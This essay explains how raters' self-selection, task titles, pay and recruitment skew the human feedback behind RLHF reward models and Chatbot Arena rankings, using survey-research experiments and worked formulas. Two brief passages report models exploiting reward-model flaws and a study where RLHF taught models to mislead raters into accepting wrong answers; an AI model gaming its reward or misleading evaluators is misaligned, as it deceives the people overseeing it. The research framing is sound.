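# How the choice of tasks determines who gives feedback to AI systems

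## How a person's decision to take part reaches a reward model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. After this training, a model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very good at answering questions helpfully or refusing dangerous requests. Developers therefore add a further stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people liked. A rater is a person who judges AI outputs, whether for pay or as a volunteer.

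Most raters choose to take part, whether by answering an advertisement, signing up with a contractor, visiting a voting site or pressing a thumbs-up button. Survey researchers call it self-selection when people decide for themselves whether to take part, which items to work on and how much to do. They have worried about it for decades because it can make a poll wrong. In AI training the error has wider effects, since raters' judgments shape how a model behaves towards everyone who uses it. In a March 2023 interview, which the survey researcher Eckman (2025) quotes in a talk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the bias that worried him most was that of the human raters.

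### From a comparison to a score

In a preference comparison, a rater judges which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the name of the South African president. The first answer is "Jacob Zuma". The second answer gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred the second. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

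No company can pay people to judge every answer a chatbot might give. So the developers train a reward model: a model that learns from human judgments to score answers, and whose scores then serve to train another model. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

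The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to both answers does not change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training uses the formula in reverse, working from raters' choices to scores. The developers usually take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For one pair of answers with many judgments, the best-fitting score difference is ln(share / (1 − share)), where "share" is the fraction of raters who preferred answer 1. If 60% preferred it, the difference is about 0.41. A real reward model has to fit many thousands of prompts with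 one set of parameters, often with only one or two judgments per pair, so its scores will not match this figure exactly, although training pushes them in the same direction.

Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The most common algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change small. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version, because without it the chatbot tends to find and exploit flaws in the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is based on the same formula, and any skew in the comparisons still affects the chatbot.

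The formula gives each answer one score and does not identify the rater, as if all raters shared the same taste and differed only by chance. When their tastes differ, the reward model fits an average over whoever supplied the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works this out for a case where the same rater judges differently under stress. Independent shifts centred on a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a lasting shift in the mix of raters' states does not. The evidence for this effect of mood is still thin, but the algebra is the same if the mix shifts because different people took part.

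*Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) compares the averaging to a voting system called the Borda count, in which an option earns a point from a voter for every rival that the voter ranks below it. Standard reward learning amounts to a Borda count when raters differ in ways the data do not record. With only two answers, this is a majority vote. In this sense, training a reward model is an election in which the voters are the people who took part.

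### How the electorate forms

Whose judgments end up in the data depends on who hears of the task, who is eligible, who accepts, which items they choose, and how many they complete.

People must hear about a task before they can decide to take part, so the way it is advertised can bias the sample before anyone makes a decision. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper that applies survey methods to AI training data, imagine a survey to find out how many American adults lack health insurance. If the researchers hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms, they will reach too few uninsured people, even if everyone they invite responds. Similarly, an advertisement for a task on a site for freelance programmers will mostly reach programmers.

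The organiser decides who is eligible to give feedback. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, whom it found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collects what OpenAI disclosed about them. The company screened candidates largely on whether they agreed with its own researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Of those who passed, 53% were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Such a screen can exclude candidates who disagree with the researchers on a matter of taste, as well as careless workers. OpenAI published no comparable information for GPT-4.

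People then decide whether to accept the task. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in the bike lane, who sees an offer to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations. The same trait makes the cyclist more likely than most to accept the job and more likely to see a violation in a doubtful photograph.

People who take part may still choose which items to rate. The clearest example is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers, because users can rate any answer but ignore nearly all of them. In Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, spread over 2% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users who press the buttons are a self-selected subset and may press them mostly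 when an answer was notably good or bad.

The amount of work each person does matters just as much. A survey ends when the questions run out, but labelling tends to continue until the labeller decides to stop, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out. A rater who completes 500 comparisons has fifty times the influence of one who stops at ten, but a table of how many people took part counts each of them as one person.

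Differences between groups multiply across these steps. Suppose 50% of one group hears of a task and 20% of those people accept, while 20% of a second group hears of it and 10% of those people accept. Then 10% of the first group takes part and 2% of the second. Members of the first group are 2.5 times as likely to hear of the task and twice as likely to accept once they have, so they are five times as likely to take part.

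Assignment is a different matter from all five. It means that the organiser, not the participant, decides who judges which item. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, the researchers hired their own labellers and built a website on which each had a profile, which let the researchers give different sets of comparisons to different people. With that arrangement nobody can drift towards favourite subjects. It has no effect on who signed up in the first place. (Self-selection has a way of creeping back in: when the same project asked its labellers about their backgrounds in a voluntary survey, 21 of them answered.)

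The way tasks are assigned also affects the feedback, unless the organiser prevents it. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, describe two participants, Alice and Bob, who can each judge one answer. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call an answer about health unsafe, and that Bob is more likely than Alice to call an answer about politics unsafe. If Alice gets the political answer and Bob the health answer, "unsafe" labels will be relatively rare. If the assignments are swapped, these labels become more common on both answers, although each person still judges one answer and both judge honestly.

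If Alice were stricter than Bob by the same margin on every subject, swapping the answers they rate would raise one answer's expected rating and lower the other's by the same amount. So when workloads are fixed, an organiser can shift the ratings overall only by using differences between raters that vary with the content. But under self-selection nobody fixes the workloads, so a rater who is strict about everything and does twice as much as anyone else lowers the ratings overall.

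### The size of the bias

A derivation shows exactly when selection does harm. Consider one pair of answers and a population who could judge it. Let y be a person's judgment, 1 for preferring answer 1 and 0 for preferring answer 2, and let p be that person's chance of taking part. The average of p over a group is the group's participation rate, the share of its members who take part in a given task when they could.

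People enter the data in proportion to p, so with many participants

participants' mean = mean(p × y) / mean(p)

Subtract the population's mean judgment from both sides and put everything over the same denominator:

participants' mean − population mean = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of p and y, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

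bias = covariance(participation rate, judgment) / mean participation rate

When participation and judgment are unrelated, the covariance is zero and selection is harmless. This holds even if very few people take part, and even if participants differ greatly from the population in age or nationality, as long as those traits are unrelated to the judgment. When participation and judgment are related, a lower average participation rate increases the bias because the rate is in the denominator. The same formula applies when people do different amounts of work, with p as the expected number of judgments a person gives.

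Survey statisticians have known versions of this result since the 1950s. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote it as a product of three terms:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, and the correlation is between taking part and the judgment. In this form, the identity is exact for any sample, random or not, and does not include the sample size as a separate term.

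Meng applied the analysis to the 2016 American presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The same arithmetic can be applied to thumbs feedback. If users rate 0.6% of turns, would be satisfied with half of all turns, and the correlation between being satisfied with a turn and rating it is 0.005, the satisfied share among rated turns will be about 3 percentage points higher than among all turns. Collecting ratings for another year at the same rate will not reduce this error.

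In a dispute over pandemic surveys, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) objected in *Big data, big problems* that Meng's framework deals only with estimates of a population average and does not account for people who answer wrongly. Both objections apply to reward models, which have to predict judgments of answers nobody has rated and learn from raters who make mistakes. Meng's formula gives the error in the feedback a reward model learns from, but only experiments on trained models can show how much of that error reaches a finished chatbot.

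### Two groups and two topics

Suppose a population has two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each. A developer wants judgments on two answers to a political prompt. In group A, 80% prefer answer 1, compared with 10% in group B. Across the whole population, 45% prefer answer 1, so answer 2 is the narrow favourite.

Now 10% of group A and 2% of group B take part, and the participants in each group have the same preferences as the rest of their group. That makes 1,000 participants from A, of whom 800 prefer answer 1, and 200 from B, of whom 20 do. Among the 1,200 participants, 820 prefer answer 1, or 68.3%. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.041 − 0.06 × 0.45 = 0.014, and dividing by the mean participation rate of 0.06 gives a bias of 23.3 percentage points. A random sample of five people would have a typical error of about that size.

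For the reward model, the sign of the score difference matters more than its size. A share of 45% corresponds to a difference of −0.20, which favours answer 2, while a share of 68.3% corresponds to +0.77, which favours answer 1. The reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order for this population, even though every participant was honest and the fitting was done correctly.

Training can then widen the gap. Liu, Shi and Sun show that, under the penalty described earlier, the ideal chatbot multiplies its starting odds between two answers by e^(score difference / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ = 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, the population's scores would lead it to favour answer 2 by about 7 to 1, while the participants' scores would lead it to favour answer 1 by more than 2,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of this ideal,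 but a moderate lean among raters can still become a near-certainty in the chatbot.

Now the developer adds a second task, on cooking, and the participation rates reverse, with 2% of A and 10% of B taking part. In this example, 70% of A and 40% of B prefer answer 1 when the request is for a recipe.

| | Participants from A | Participants from B | Prefer answer 1, population | Prefer answer 1, participants | Score difference, population | Score difference, participants |
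|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1,000 | 200 | 45% | 68.3% | −0.20 | +0.77 |
| Cooking | 200 | 1,000 | 55% | 45% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Both | 1,200 | 1,200 | | | | |

Each group supplies 1,200 judgments in total, but one supplies five sixths of those on politics and the other supplies five sixths of those on cooking, and both rankings come out reversed. This is topic-specific selection, in which the difference between groups' participation rates varies by subject. Weighting means counting some participants' answers more than others' so that the total matches the population. Weighting by the overall totals would not help, because these already match, so the developer would have to weight each topic separately.

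Random assignment could fix the problem in this example. If the developer recruited the same 2,400 people and assigned them both topics at random, each topic would get about as many judgments from A as from B, and the shares would return to roughly 45% and 55%. This assumes that people do the tasks they are given. If raters skip political items, or quit when too many appear, the original problem returns, and a developer who sees only the overall totals cannot detect it.

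### Representative of whom

So far "the population" has meant groups A and B in equal numbers, but that was a choice of reference population, the people whose judgments the feedback is meant to represent. Suppose the developer wanted the model to suit its current users, and five out of six of them belonged to group A. Then 68.3% would be exactly right for the political prompt, and the selection that looked harmful would have produced a representative sample, even though the data are the same. Whether a set of raters is representative has no answer until someone specifies the reference population.

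Developers and researchers often don't specify whose preferences a reward model should represent. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge in a footnote that they haven't distinguished between the people who regularly use a model and the people it affects, and they leave the question for later work. These are very different groups for a system that helps screen job applicants. Even once the population is chosen, Liu, Shi and Sun consider what to estimate an open problem: an average preference, a separate preference for each subgroup, one for each person, or a compromise that no group would find terrible.

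According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends partly on how the sample was formed, so if nobody chooses a reference population, the recruitment process determines which population the score reflects.

Recruiting diverse raters is not quite enough either. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that when only a few people judge each item, it is unlikely that any of them has the relevant background. Many projects then keep only the majority label, which discards the minority's view. In the political example, a large and perfectly representative panel would split 45 to 55, but a majority rule would record only that answer 2 won.

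### When skill matters more

All of this assumes that the developer wants to know the raters' opinions. But some tasks have answers that don't depend on what most people think, such as whether a computer program works or who is president of South Africa. On those tasks, a representative sample of the public will reproduce the public's mistakes.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks by whether the true label is the same for everyone. In some tasks, each item has one true label, and a rater's label is that truth plus error, which may come from a confusing item, a lasting trait of the rater, or a passing lapse such as tiredness. One example is the claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of bone fractures. A rater with medical knowledge marks it true on both attempts, and a rater without it marks it false on both, so averaging their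 labels would not be sensible. In other tasks, such as judging whether a remark is hateful, the true label can differ from person to person, and the disagreement is part of what the model ought to learn. The paper offers a statistical test of which description fits a given dataset better, which is useful because developers tend to assume one or the other.

Raters who cannot check an answer will reward whatever looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. Raters also became more likely to accept wrong answers. A panel better at finding bugs might have helped, but it is not obvious that a more representative one would have.

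Self-selection can even be an advantage on such tasks. Suppose a fifth of the population can program and spots the faulty one of two programs 90% of the time, while everyone else guesses. A random sample would choose correctly 58% of the time. If programmers take part at ten times the rate of other people, participants would choose correctly 79% of the time. The covariance between participation and judgment is positive, as in the political example, but here it makes the data more accurate.

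Developers have differed on whether to screen raters for agreement, sometimes without stating their choice explicitly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts InstructGPT, which screened for agreement, with Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, which did little such filtering. Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The paper interprets this as treating raters as sources of evidence, who would be chosen for their ability to think through hard questions, rather than as anyone's delegates.

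A single comparison can call for both expert knowledge and personal preference. When two answers give medical advice, a doctor is better placed to judge whether the dose is right, but patients have at least as good a claim to be asked how bluntly to describe the risks. The rater usually has to answer both questions with a single choice.

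## Experiments on how a study's title, topic and pay change who signs up

Anyone who posts a rating task has to choose its title, description and pay, and each of these can change who accepts. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied such choices since at least the 1970s. Most of their experiments involve questionnaires or student studies, not AI feedback, but they can isolate the effect of an invitation, which records of chatbot use can't do. When researchers decide at random who sees which invitation, any difference in who accepts must come from the invitation or from chance.

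### Why the same invitation works on some people only

Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, proposed that each feature of a survey request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment, matters differently to different people. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to a particular person, and its salience is how much the request emphasizes it. Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, also list valence, which is whether the feature attracts or deters the person.

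Suppose a task pays $5 for rating chatbot answers about gun laws. A gun owner with strong views may accept because of the topic, and a student who needs money may accept because of the $5. Someone who hates political arguments may refuse despite the $5. If the title is "Rate chatbot answers for $5", the topic has the same leverage but no salience, so only the money can influence the decision.

One motive can therefore substitute for another. Groves and colleagues found that money raised cooperation less when community involvement was likely to motivate people anyway. Pay should then raise participation most among people who don't care about the topic, which would reduce the bias. Suppose half of a population cares about a topic, and 80% of that half prefer answer 1, compared with 40% of the indifferent half, so the true share is 60%. Without pay, 40% of the interested half and 10% of the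 indifferent half take part, and 72% of participants prefer answer 1. If pay raises participation to 45% and 35%, that share falls to 62.5%.

### Birdwatchers and professional respondents

Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, tested the theory with surveys on five topics, samples from five populations with known links to those topics, and two incentive conditions. They predicted that people would cooperate more readily on topics that interested them, that money would reduce this difference, and that the difference would bias the surveys' key results. The first prediction held, as Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026) note in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*. But Boyle and colleagues point out that the study measured interest only indirectly and compared different people, when ideally the same people would have received requests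 on several topics.

*The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2006 experiment by Groves and other colleagues that bears on the predictions about money and bias. The researchers posted questionnaires to members of the American Birding Association, donors to the World Wildlife Fund and the general public. When the stated topic was birdwatching, the birding members responded at much higher rates than the other two groups. Among the wildlife donors who replied, those sent the bird version were much more likely to report having watched birds in the past year than those sent a version about shopping mall design. This difference was smaller when the researchers enclosed $2.

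The theory predicts this result, but the bird questionnaire had a large picture of a bird on its cover, which may have helped people remember, so some of the difference could come from how people answered rather than who replied. This was also the only one of the team's several experiments varying the topic that found a significant effect.

Tourangeau and colleagues then ran their own test on people who answer surveys regularly. They asked 3,000 members of two online survey panels about gun control and other subjects. A month later they invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey. The invitation gave the topic as either crime prevention or gun control policies, and named one of three invented sponsors: a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence, or a centre for the study of crime. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the invitation.

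Changing the stated topic or sponsor made almost no difference to who took part. The completion rate was 67.8% when the topic was crime prevention and 67.0% when it was gun control, and it ranged from 66.0% to 68.2% across the sponsors. People who cared more about the stated topic were no more likely to respond. Belonging to five or more panels was a far better predictor of whether someone responded.

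But the topic did affect some answers. People expressed slightly more support for gun control when the invitation mentioned crime prevention than when it mentioned gun control. Since similar groups of people signed up in both cases, the wording probably changed how they understood the questions. A rating task called "Find unsafe answers" might make raters stricter in the same way, even if it didn't change who signed up.

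The null result on participation comes from people who would answer a survey about almost anything, since only 4.1% of those invited from one panel and 14.8% from the other had completed the first survey. Raters who do many paid tasks a week are probably more like them than like birdwatchers who receive an unexpected questionnaire in the post.

When asked, people say that a survey's topic matters a great deal to whether they would take part. In Boyle and colleagues' study of nearly 2,000 members of a mobile survey panel, 47% said they would definitely answer a government survey on a topic they considered very important, compared with 5% for one they considered "not too important". The gun control experiment gives reason to doubt how well these stated intentions predict behaviour, at least among regular respondents.

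If topic affects participation, it will affect some groups more than others. Gummer and colleagues asked members of a randomly sampled German panel how interesting they would find questions on ten topics. Women were more interested than men in all six personal topics, such as well-being, and less interested in the economy and society. Older people were more interested in all four political topics. However, the background traits and attitudes in the analysis explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in interest in personal topics and 13% to 32% in political ones. Weighting by age, gender and education would therefore leave most differences in interest uncorrected.

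The results also depended on how people were recruited. Political attitudes ranked ninth out of ten in that panel but tied for first among people the researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads.

### Slogans for volunteers

*Framing Effect* (August, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018) came closest to isolating the effect of advertising. It used LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take short psychological tests without pay and see their own results. Five people brainstormed slogans for three existing tests, on colour perception, memory and thinking style. The researchers then sorted the slogans by the motive each appealed to: supporting science, learning about yourself, comparing yourself with others, or relieving boredom and having fun. They kept six slogans per test, adding a few of their own.

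In the first study, 59 visitors saw every possible pair of slogans for the same test and picked the slogan in each pair that would make them more likely to take part. A slogan's score was the number of times it was chosen over the other five. Slogans on learning about yourself scored 3.19 on average, and slogans on supporting science scored 1.90, the lowest of the four groups.

The second study measured behaviour. When volunteers finished any of five LabintheWild tests, the results page advertised two more, each with a randomly chosen slogan. Of 3,055 people who finished a test, 536 clicked through to another. The researchers analysed motives, age and gender for the 2,670 who supplied all three.

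For the thinking-style test, the slogan "Support research on the way we think!" drew 2.90% of the people who saw it, and "Do you think like others?" drew 11.51%. This fourfold difference, almost 9 percentage points, is between the worst and best slogans for one test. Averaged over the three tests, slogans about learning about yourself beat slogans about science by only 3 points. The exact wording of a slogan could matter more than the motive it appeals to. "Can you decode an alien language?" drew 14.52% and "Can you predict the weather?" drew 4.15%, although both advertised the memory test and appealed to fun.

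The slogans also changed the mix of motives, but not as their wording suggests. Volunteers who clicked on a slogan about learning about yourself rated boredom as a reason for taking part at 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for slogans about fun and boredom and 3.09 for slogans about comparison. Earlier research on the same site had linked boredom to dropping out and paying less attention, so a popular slogan may attract more volunteers but less careful ones.

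Age and gender did not differ significantly between the groups that the slogans attracted. This counts against the idea, suggested by some research on job advertisements, that any change of wording will shift the demographics. Moderate shifts are still possible, because a typical comparison of two kinds of slogan involved about 240 people. By a standard power calculation, a comparison of that size would miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share of women about two times in three. Everyone had also just finished one test on the site, so the experiment could not show whether a slogan would have kept some people away altogether. An organiser who checked only age and gender would have missed the change in boredom and concluded that the slogans had no effect on the sample.

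### Titles on student sign-up sheets

Older studies found larger differences in personality. *Assessing Self-Selection Bias as a Function of Experiment Title and Description* (Sutton and Edlund, 2019) describes a 1989 study in which Jackson and colleagues let students sign up for "Personality Feedback" or "Proofreading". Those who chose "Personality Feedback" were more extraverted, broad-minded and self-assured. But that study also required a speech in front of experts, which would put off shy students whatever its title. A 1973 study by Silverman and Margulis came closer to isolating the effect of the title. Students who had signed up for "Color Preferences" learned on arrival that the study was not ready and that they could take a personality test instead. They were less extraverted than students who had signed up for "Personality Assessment".

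Sutton and Edlund advertised a laboratory study on the effect of either "positive" or "negative" emotions on decisions, changing only that word. Among the 250 students who took part, those who signed up for the "negative" version averaged 16.56 on a measure of negative mood that runs from 10 to 50, compared with 14.96 for the "positive" version. They also completed more word fragments as negative words, an average of 1.42 out of 5 compared with 1.11. Only one version was available each semester, so a gloomier semester could have produced these differences. Reading the title could also have changed how students described their moods.

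In a second experiment, conducted online, Sutton and Edlund gave the same study a title about either "personality" or "proof reading", swapping the titles weekly. The 165 students did not differ significantly in extraversion or mood between the two titles. Sutton and Edlund suggest that titles matter less online, where taking part requires little commitment. They acknowledge that the two experiments also differed in topic, so comparing them can't show whether the online setting explains the result. August and colleagues' results suggest that wording can still strongly affect how many people agree to take part online.

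### Pay and the time of posting

The form of payment, as well as the amount, can change who takes part. August and colleagues summarise a 2016 experiment by Hsieh and Kocielnik on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers' values influenced whether they preferred a fixed payment or a lottery, and the people attracted by the lottery produced more ideas in a brainstorming task. A developer who wants varied attempts to break a model might prefer those workers, but using a lottery to recruit people for an opinion survey could skew the results.

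The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus and co-authors report in the *Abstract Book* (2022) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) that people who take many surveys were less interested in politics and knew less about it than other respondents. They suspect that frequent respondents come for the money and the others for the topic, which would pull the results in opposite directions. A mix of the two groups might give results that are about right on average, but nobody could know that without measuring both motives.

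Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether the time a task is posted changes who signs up. Workers on Mechanical Turk often sort tasks by date, so a new task mostly reaches whoever is online. A 2013 study by Komarov and colleagues found that the balance of men and women differed between morning and evening. *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014) posted the same survey at about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. every day for a week, with 50 places each time. The morning and evening samples did not differ significantly in country, income, education, age or gender. Gender did vary by weekday, with men making up 36% of respondents on Saturday and 57% on Thursday.

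The weekday finding is weak. The researchers ran ten tests, covering five traits and two ways of dividing the week. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one would give a result this strong by luck is about 26%. The researchers also sampled only one Thursday. Spreading a task over several days is easy and guards against a weekday effect if there is one.

### Titles that mention AI

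On platforms that collect data for language models, different tasks attract very different groups. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Bias and Reassignment*, studied a Chinese platform where users choose a task, put a question to several models and pick the best answer. People with doctorates made up 81.75% of participants in a task called "Weak Correlation Reasoning", against 14.4% for tasks on average. Self-selection can bring in expertise, as with the programmers in the earlier example, but reviewers accepted 43% of the doctorate holders' work on this task, compared with 51% of their work overall, perhaps because the task was hard. The tasks differed in content as well as name, so we can't tell from these figures how much the title contributed.

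Tourangeau and colleagues' design could also test whether mentioning "AI" in a study's title changes who signs up. Researchers would first ask people about their attitudes to AI. A month later, they would invite everyone to the same rating task, randomly assigning each person a title that mentions AI or one that does not. Comparing the earlier attitudes of those who accepted under each title would show whether the word attracts enthusiasts or critics. Asking again afterwards would show whether the title had changed their attitudes.

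### Vague titles and disturbing content

If a topic attracts an unrepresentative group, the organiser could leave it out of the title. Gummer and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which invitations got a higher response rate when they did not mention a political topic. Sutton and Edlund recommend keeping emotionally loaded words out of study descriptions. Leaving out the topic does little harm in a survey on politics, but people who train AI systems may have to read hate speech, graphic violence or messages about self-harm, and a vague title prevents them from avoiding this material.

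For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks involving sensitive material for companies and universities. Some wrote explicit warnings. Others listed keywords such as "toxicity", or mentioned only that the material might be sensitive. One, who was collecting people's concerns about sensitive topics, preferred to describe the task as gathering views on a computer system, because a fuller description might influence the answers. Two worried that detailed disclosure or screening would leave them with too few workers. Another recalled a worker who said the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

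Even when a study's title is vague, its topic still affects who takes part, because workers who find the material unbearable can leave once they see it. One designer let workers quit at any time but did not pay those who did, which puts pressure on anyone who needs the money to keep going. Those who stay may make less effort. Another designer noticed more short, vague answers when the warning had been inadequate. These are designers' impressions, and the interviews did not measure how much a warning changes the labels, but they give some reason to doubt that hiding the topic produces better data.

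An organiser could instead recruit people under a general title, describe the content fully before they see any of it, and pay them for their time if they leave. Some people would still drop out because of the topic, but the organiser would know who they were and when they left, and could compare their earlier ratings with those of the people who stayed.

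## Chatbot Arena: voters who arrive on their own and bring their own questions

In most of these studies, an organiser decided what the task was about, but visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, choose what to ask. They also choose whether to come, whether to vote on the answers and how often to return. An unusual result could therefore come from unusual voters, unusual questions or both.

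### How the site works

A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation cannot influence it. The site picks the two models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of its voting records, explains, but visitors choose their own questions.

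The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first. It led the second model by 7 points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons, and the tenth by 26 points, which corresponds to about 54%. With margins this narrow, a modest change in who votes or what they ask could reorder the top ten.

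Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company called LMArena in 2025. In January 2026 it took its present name, Arena, and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In June its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had reached totals of more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although visitors can also chat with a single model, which gives them nothing to compare.

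Arena now has separate leaderboards for web development, images, video, documents, search and the longer tasks that models carry out as agents. According to Arena's help pages, readers can also filter the rankings by category, such as prompts from expert contributors or prompts associated with particular occupations. A lawyer can use these filters to find votes on legal questions, but the filters don't show whether the voters resemble lawyers or any other group.

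### Who votes

The software writer Simon Willison (2025) describes the site as home to "a large community of model enthusiasts". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, found that its users lean towards software developers. Neither description comes from a survey of voters, and the public voting records can't substitute for one.

Those records, which run to August 2024, identify each voter only by a scrambled code derived from a network address. They don't include age, gender, occupation or education. Because the code comes from a network address, students on one university network may look like a single voter, and someone who votes from home and then from a phone may look like two.

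The records show that participation is uneven. In the period that Chen and colleagues studied, about 492,000 identifiers cast 1.8 million votes, fewer than four each on average. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on models that had not changed, which made up most of the total. If each identifier were one person, voters in that group would have, on average, about 28 times the influence of voters outside it.

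The earlier formula for the bias requires the covariance between people's participation and their judgments. Arena's records contain judgments only from people who took part and don't show which groups those people belong to, so nobody can use them to calculate the bias or to weight the voters to match a reference population. Arena now invites visitors to create accounts, which could make it easier to follow one person over time, but the site would still have to ask for that person's age or job.

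### What they ask

More is known about the questions. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 released conversations in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. They suspect that an audience with many developers also submits too many mathematics problems and puzzles, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded anyone who wanted help with a long document.

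The site's own suggestions may reinforce this pattern. In November 2026 Arena's front page offered visitors six ideas, all of which involved building software: create a landing page, build a dashboard, make a game, turn a design into code, build a full web application and launch an online shop. Visitors can still ask about a rash or a landlord, but the suggestions draw more attention to software.

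Many prompts are repeats. Cohere, an AI company with models on the site, received 197,217 single-message conversations between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, 20% of each month's conversations were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word. People with a practical problem rarely type the same words as a stranger, so some of these visitors were probably trying out well-known test questions.

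The mix of questions also changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The timing suggests that the new leaderboard attracted Chinese speakers, though other events could have brought them.

A change in the mix of questions can alter the ranking even if no voter changes their mind. Suppose model A beats model B on 55% of coding questions and 47% of all others. If half the questions are about coding, A wins 51% overall and leads by about 7 rating points. If coding falls to 35% of questions, A wins 49.8% and falls to second place.

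Removing models from the site makes the problem worse, because their ratings reflect only the questions people asked while they were there. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model A beat model B 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Removing B before the second task became common changed the final order of the four.

Real votes also differ by language. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. It then looks for a model, or a random mixture of models, that no other model would beat on average. With all the votes pooled, the result was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Maximising the win rate in whichever language group fared worst instead gave a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Speakers of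 different languages may have different tastes, or the models may write some languages better than others. Either way, the pooled winner depends on how many people from each group vote.

### How votes reach trained models

In June 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. Angelopoulos later wrote that voters were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared taking part to democracy. Unlike Chatbot Arena, an election has a list of eligible voters and usually allows each of them one vote.

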